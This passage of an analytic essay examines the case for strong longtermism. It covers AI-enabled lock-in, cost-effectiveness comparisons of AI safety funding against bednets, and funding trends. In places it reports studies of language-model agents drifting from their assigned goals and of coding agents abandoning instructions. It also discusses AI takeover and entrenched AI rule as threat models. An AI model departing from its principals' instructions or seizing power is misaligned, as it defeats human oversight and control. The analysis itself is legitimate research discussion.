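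Their argument is about what would be feasible, and they say little about how likely anyone is to do it. They also decline to discuss whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover, so their case supports entrenched rule more directly than it supports takeover. An AI that had seized power could copy itself exactly, but to build more capable successors it would have to solve its own version of the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI pursue the goals its designer intends.

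### What could settle this century

MacAskill accepts their argument and adds other ways in which early events could have lasting effects. Rulers might stop ageing, or fill every important post with copies of themselves. Societies could choose the values of the AIs they create, and perhaps those of their children. A dictatorship could then have subjects who sincerely supported it, and would not need to spy on them. People might also alter their own minds so that no evidence could change their religious or political beliefs.

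Other mechanisms reduce disruption from outside. At technological maturity, when every major invention has been made, no new technology could upset the existing order. A single world power would face no competitors. Without a single world power, rivals could still coexist permanently if territory became much easier to defend than to attack. MacAskill thinks this is plausible for star systems, in which case the first groups to claim them might keep them forever.

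He also argues that a ruler doesn't need to start with the technology for permanent control. A government that is secure for ten years might use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose each stage is twice as long as the last and has a 90% chance of success. The regime then has about a 12% chance of completing 20 stages, which would take more than ten million years. If it instead had a 90% chance of surviving each decade, its chance of lasting even 1,000 years would be below one in 30,000. The regime's long-term survival therefore depends almost entirely on whether its control becomes more secure over time.

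MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread around their average. If V is the value of the future and C is what happens this century, then

Var(V) = E[Var(V | C)] + Var(E[V | C])

The first term on the right is the uncertainty we should expect to remain in 2100, which he puts at about two-thirds of the total. This would be true if, for example, there were a one-in-three chance that events this century completely settled the future's value, and otherwise they settled nothing.

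He attributes most of the reduction to things other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI, so those two together account for less than a sixth of the total variance. If he is right, the 2021 paper's focus on extinction and AI leaves out much of what could be settled soon, although those other things include entrenchment by human rulers. The estimate is a personal judgement, and he gives no calculation for it.

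### Drift, rivals and the historical record

Experiments on current AI agents give some evidence about whether goals drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They gave each model a goal, such as maximising profit, then showed it news and emails that favoured a conflicting goal, such as cutting emissions. All four drifted to some extent, though the best kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

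In the same simulation, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found almost no drift under this pressure in any model they tested except the old GPT-4o-mini. But when the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, many continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across their tests. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) adds that coding agents readily abandoned instructions that conflicted with strongly held values, such as security and privacy, but tended to keep the values themselves. Violations generally increased as context accumulated.

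These results support regular resets, since a reset removes the accumulated context. They also show a risk that supervisors will pick up the drift from the records they check. Otherwise, the experiments provide little evidence about a regime lasting a million years, because they cover short tasks and the models had none of the safeguards that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose.

Designers also don't have to make an AI's goals permanent. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) observes that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to preserve it, because the agent is less likely to achieve the goal if it stops pursuing it. But the paper describes a way to design goals so that the agent accepts updates to them through an approved channel. An AI ruler with such goals would be only as stable as whoever controlled the channel.

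Rivals are another possible source of change. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because the technology spreads easily, the state can't imprison a disobedient AI agent, and machines aren't loyal in the human sense. The last point doesn't seem decisive, because a regime needs its AIs to behave reliably, not to feel loyal. The objection is stronger against a dictator who deploys AI before knowing how to control it. Such a regime might well fall, but perhaps to its own AI, in which case the result would be AI takeover instead of entrenched rule.

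The most obvious historical reason for scepticism is that no government has lasted for anything like the periods at issue. But Greaves and MacAskill, discussing whether a fund for the far future could survive, mention the King's School in Canterbury, founded in 597. If such institutions had a 2% chance of failing each year, the school's chance of lasting until now would have been less than one in a trillion. Values can also outlive the institutions that produced them. *Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI should serve, cites evidence that Italian cities that governed themselves in the Middle Ages still have more civic capital (roughly, habits of trust and cooperation) than others.

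These examples show persistence over centuries. Even a one in 10,000 chance of failure each year would make survival for a million years practically impossible. The case that AI rule would last that long therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that new technology will remove the old causes of change. In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill accepted, as a consequence, that strong longtermism is less likely to have been true for a donor living 100 or 1,000 years ago.

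Rulers who could make their values permanent might choose not to. A forum post, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, argues that most people are basically good in good circumstances, and that a ruler with secure power and a truthful superintelligence would keep refining their beliefs and values. MacAskill is less hopeful, because people who become dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, and a dictator never has to hear an opposing argument.

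Staying open-minded also becomes less likely over time. If a ruler had a 0.1% chance each year of making some values permanent, the chance of it happening within 5,000 years would be over 99%. But if careful reflection led most rulers to similar values before then, it would matter much less who had taken power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that such convergence is possible among institutions that take philosophy seriously. Greaves and MacAskill's argument requires at least two attractor states that differ significantly in value, and with such convergence, AI rule could last for millions of years without providing them.

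## Why the argument ranks AI risk so high, and what influence it has had

Someone deciding where to donate also needs to know how much the money would reduce the risk. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that AI has a 0.1% or higher chance of causing a catastrophe at least as bad as human extinction over the coming century. They also estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Together, these estimates give a reduction in risk of one in 100,000.

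Each $100 of that billion lowers the risk by one in a trillion. If 10^24 lives are at stake, this saves a trillion lives in expectation. On the two smaller estimates of the number of future lives, it saves a million or 100.

Greaves and MacAskill do the same for two other dangers. They put the risk of an extinction-level pandemic this century at one in 22,000, and assume that spending $250 billion on healthcare systems would cut it by 1%. The chance that an asteroid more than 10 km wide hits the Earth this century is about one in 150 million. They assume that such an impact has a 1% chance of killing everyone, that advance warning would cut this danger by a twentieth, and that finding the remaining asteroids would cost $1.2 billion.

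The table shows the expected number of lives saved per $100. The last column, calculated from the same inputs, gives the chance that spending the whole sum would prevent a catastrophe.

| Use of money | 10^24 future lives | 10^18 | 10^14 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 | 1 in 100,000 for $1 billion |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 | 1 in 2.2 million for $250 billion |
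| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 | 1 in 300 billion for $1.2 billion |
| Bednets (near future only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | |

All three long-term options beat bednets on the two larger estimates. On the smallest, only AI does, by a factor of 4,000. Pandemic preparedness falls slightly short, but it would match bednets if the same reduction in risk cost about $180 billion. This is quite possible, since Greaves and MacAskill describe $250 billion as the extreme upper end of the expected cost.

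By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, AI spending does about 5,500 times as much good as pandemic spending. AI's higher risk accounts for a factor of 22, and the remaining factor of 250 comes from assuming that a 1% cut in the risk costs $1 billion for AI and $250 billion for pandemics. The ranking therefore depends mostly on how much a given amount of money reduces each risk, and they say there is no hard quantitative evidence on this for AI. Their best evidence is for asteroid detection, which ranks below both AI and pandemics.

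Still, AI spending would compare well with bednets even if the AI estimate were much too high. A continuing extinction risk of 1% per century would shrink the smallest estimate of the future population a hundredfold, but $100 spent on AI would still save one life in expectation, 40 times as many as $100 spent on bednets.

### Risk and spending since 2021

The 0.1% figure was cautious even in 2021. Greaves and MacAskill cited a survey of 352 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a larger survey in 2023 found the same median, and a mean of 16.2%, among the 1,321 researchers who answered a question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

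More recent forecasts concern a milder event, an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of the world's people within five years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2100 if AI progress is rapid up to 2030, and 2% if it is slow. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a median answer of 10% from 241 language models given the researchers' question, but this is hardly independent evidence, since the models were trained on what people have written.

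Spending on AI safety has changed far more than estimates of AI risk. Greaves and MacAskill call neglectedness crucial to their argument, and in 2021 they could name only one major foundation with AI safety and policy as a key focus, Open Philanthropy, which spent under $30 million a year on them. The same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, which would make one funder's annual budget roughly equal to the hypothetical sum in the 2021 calculation.

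How much this weakens the argument depends on how fast returns diminish. Greaves and Tarsney consider a logarithmic model, in which the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent. If total spending on AI safety has risen about 33-fold, the estimate for the smallest future drops from 100 lives per $100 to three, which is still 120 times the figure for bednets.

The same model shows how much spending the argument could require. Greaves and Tarsney suppose that the world spends 0.001% of its GDP, about $1 billion a year, on reducing existential risk. If an extra dollar there does 10 times as much good as a dollar given to someone in extreme poverty, the best level of spending is about 0.25% of world GDP; at 10,000 times as much good, it is about 71%. At a ratio of 4,000, the 2021 figure for AI against bednets, it would be half of world GDP.

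Greaves and Tarsney think the case for this model is far from conclusive. They also find it somewhat more plausible that, after a modest investment in direct safety work, the best remaining ways to reduce risk would be measures such as good government and education, which people alive today want anyway. But the usual argument supports only a significant increase over what the world spends now. Greaves and MacAskill say they aren't sure strong longtermism would still be true if 10% of world GDP already went to the best long-term projects.

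### Arbitrary numbers

In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill named three weak points in their case: the cost-effectiveness numbers, cluelessness and fanaticism. They have some sympathy with the complaint that their conclusion just reflects their own guesses about cost-effectiveness, but they reply that the guesses needed to avoid that conclusion are unreasonable. For example, if there are only 10^14 future lives, the risk from AI is 0.001%, and $1 billion removes 0.001% of that risk, then spending on AI safety saves 0.001 lives per $100, and bednets do 25 times as much good.

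A sceptic doesn't have to go that far. With 10^14 lives and a 0.1% risk, bednets do more good if spending $1 billion on safety research averts fewer than one in 400,000 of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur. That seems much too pessimistic as a view about whether safety research ever achieves its aim, but it is easier to defend as a view about the net effect, after subtracting whatever harm the research does.

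### Could the money do harm?

Cluelessness therefore matters more than imprecise numbers, because it can leave us unsure whether the money helps at all. Greaves and MacAskill argue that spending on AI safety differs from a trivial choice because it has an intended effect. They think it would be overly pessimistic to insist that success is no more likely than the opposite. But they say very little about how the work might backfire. A commenter on MichaelA's *Thoughts on "The Case for Strong Longtermism"* (2021) raised this worry about the 2019 version of the paper, pointing out that knowledge and resources can end up in the wrong hands.

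In one of Greaves and MacAskill's own scenarios, a dictator uses superintelligence to entrench his rule. He would need a system that reliably does what he intends, which is what AI safety research tries to provide. Work that prevents AI takeover might therefore make entrenched human rule more likely. Safety research could also make AI more useful and so speed up its deployment.

Suppose $1 billion averts 1% of AI catastrophes but causes new ones equal to 0.9% of the original number. With 10^14 future lives, spending $100 on AI safety then saves 10 lives instead of 100, which is still far more than the same amount spent on bednets would save. If the new catastrophes come to 1.1%, the $100 causes a net loss of 10 lives. A larger future multiplies both the gain and the loss, so the huge numbers that the rest of the argument relies on can't settle whether the spending does more good than harm.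 MichaelA replied to the commenter that short-term projects have downside risks too, and that people can model these risks and try to avoid them. That is true, but nobody has yet done this for AI safety well enough to settle the question.

A related worry is that we haven't thought of the most important considerations. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to spread Christianity by force because they didn't know how valuable science would become. They respond by adding a catch-all possibility, "everything I haven't thought of", to the calculation, and by judging a decision by what the person knew at the time. This keeps the method usable, but someone still has to put a value on the catch-all, and the medieval example gives no reason to expect a positive one.

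Some philosophers conclude that we should use a range of probabilities instead of a single number. One option is then better than another only if it has the higher expected value throughout the range. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable range includes 0.001 lives per $100, though they are less sure of this than of their reply about single estimates. If there is a serious possibility that AI safety work backfires, the range might even include negative figures. In that case we couldn't say that AI safety work is either better or worse than bednets.

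Greaves and MacAskill consider ambiguity aversion, the preference for gambles with known odds, irrational. They add that an altruist who has it should care about uncertainty in how the world turns out, not in how much difference their own money makes. Humanity's survival is already very uncertain, and they see no reason to think that, for example, preparing for pandemics makes it more uncertain.

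Greaves and MacAskill also suggest that if a society can't tell which projects work, it could pay for research to find out or save the money until a good opportunity appears. MichaelA called this argument important and said that non-longtermists sometimes overlook it. But research helps only if it can eventually produce an answer, and saving is a poor plan if the decisive period for AI is the next few years.

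### Tiny probabilities

Fanaticism is a problem for the argument even if every estimate is right. Greaves and MacAskill compare saving 1,000 people for certain with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble has 1,000 times the expected value, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one, and the 1,000 people will die.

"The Case for Strong Longtermism" replies that society's chances of success are not that small. People wear seat belts and cycle helmets to guard against risks of about one in a million, and Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion spent on AI safety has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing catastrophe. AI is again a special case, because on their figures $250 billion for pandemic preparedness has a chance of success slightly below one in a million, and further asteroid detection has a far lower chance.

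An individual donor has a much smaller chance of making the difference. Someone who gives $10,000 pays for one part in 100,000 of the $1 billion programme, so their chance is one in ten billion. Greaves and MacAskill concede that everyday life has hardly any examples of people acting sensibly on such small odds. They still tentatively trust the conclusion about society, and they doubt our intuitions about very small probabilities.

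They also cite an argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas that avoiding fanaticism has consequences that are hard to accept. The argument starts with a certainty of saving 1,000 lives. Each step then multiplies the chance of success by 0.99 and the number of lives by ten. Each step looks like an improvement, but after about 2,750 steps the chance of success is below one in a trillion. If each gamble is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, the last must be better than the first. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to say that, at some step, no increase in the number of lives could make up for a slightly smaller chance of saving them.

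This shows that both positions are uncomfortable, but that is not a reason to accept fanaticism. Even with the smallest estimate of the future's size, the one in 100,000 estimate for AI spending gives a society reason to act without first deciding whether to accept fanaticism.

### Influence on AI priorities

Greaves and MacAskill argue that a philanthropist does more good in expectation by funding AI safety than by funding work on poverty, and that a graduate choosing between development economics and AI safety research should choose AI safety. They name organisations working on AI safety, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

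Some funders have similar aims. Greaves and Tarsney note that in 2021 Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, listed longtermism first among its core values. Longview has directed $266 million towards reducing AI risk since 2018, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life, and 86% of the $34 million it granted in 2025 went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

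None of this shows that the paper caused the spending. Longview dates from 2018 and the Long-Term Future Fund, another AI safety funder, from 2017, so both existed before the paper's first version appeared in September 2019. The paper's influence on philosophical debate is clearer. Tarsney and Thorstad wrote about the same questions, and MichaelA called the paper one of the two best introductions to longtermism as philosophy, but did not recommend it as a guide to what longtermists should prioritise.

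Many people also care about AI risk for reasons that have nothing to do with the distant future. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, says it is expanding because transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and does not mention far-future generations. It also set aside $175 million in 2026 for projects that GiveWell recommends, which is hard to reconcile with a strict application of strong longtermism. People who simply don't want to die can also agree with the 2023 statement, signed by hundreds of prominent people, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025).

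The 2021 figures can be turned into a case of this kind. If an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, and the risk of one is 0.1%, then $100 spent on AI safety saves 0.008 lives in expectation, about a third of what bednets achieve. With the surveyed researchers' median of 5%, and the same assumption about what $1 billion buys, it saves 0.4, or 16 times as many as bednets. The far future would still account for nearly all the expected benefit, so this is no objection to strong longtermism. But someone who accepts the 5% risk and the assumption about what $1 billion buys can put AI safety ahead of bednets without accepting strong longtermism.

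### From extinction to power

Longtermists have recently shifted their focus away from extinction. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi criticise Maxipok, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. In their example, a world government would cut this century's extinction risk from 1% to zero but make the whole future 5% less valuable by locking in authoritarian control. Altruists following Maxipok would choose the world government, even though it would lower the future's expected value from 99% to 95% of its full value.

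The rule works well if nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi reject this picture, partly because groups with different values may divide space among themselves, which could produce almost any outcome in between. They want longtermists to work on any issue that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, including the rights of digital beings and the distribution of power when advanced AI arrives.

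Readers of the forum version, *Against Maxipok*, objected that Bostrom had offered only a rule of thumb, which needn't be right every time. One suggested that most bad lock-ins would destroy over 90% of the future's value, and so would count as existential catastrophes anyway. Another pointed out that rival governments would find it much easier to agree not to end the world than to agree on which values should shape it. This practical objection seems the hardest to answer, because the broader goal requires people to settle the questions they disagree on most.

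Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, attributes the shift away from extinction partly to better prospects for aligning AI and to worries about American government. She also suspects social reasons, because many newer allies don't care about the extremely distant future and find concentrated power easier to believe in than extinction. She remains unsure how far to shift her own focus, since she still expects most effects other than extinction to fade over time.

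MacAskill replied that AI safety was never mainly about extinction, because an AI that disempowered humanity would still build a civilisation. He puts the chance that an event by 2100 will stop Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars at below 1%, and the chance that one will meaningfully change the long-term value of civilisation at above 50%. He guesses that the communities concerned still devote 10 to 100 times as much money and labour to AI safety as to preventing people from using AI to seize extreme power.
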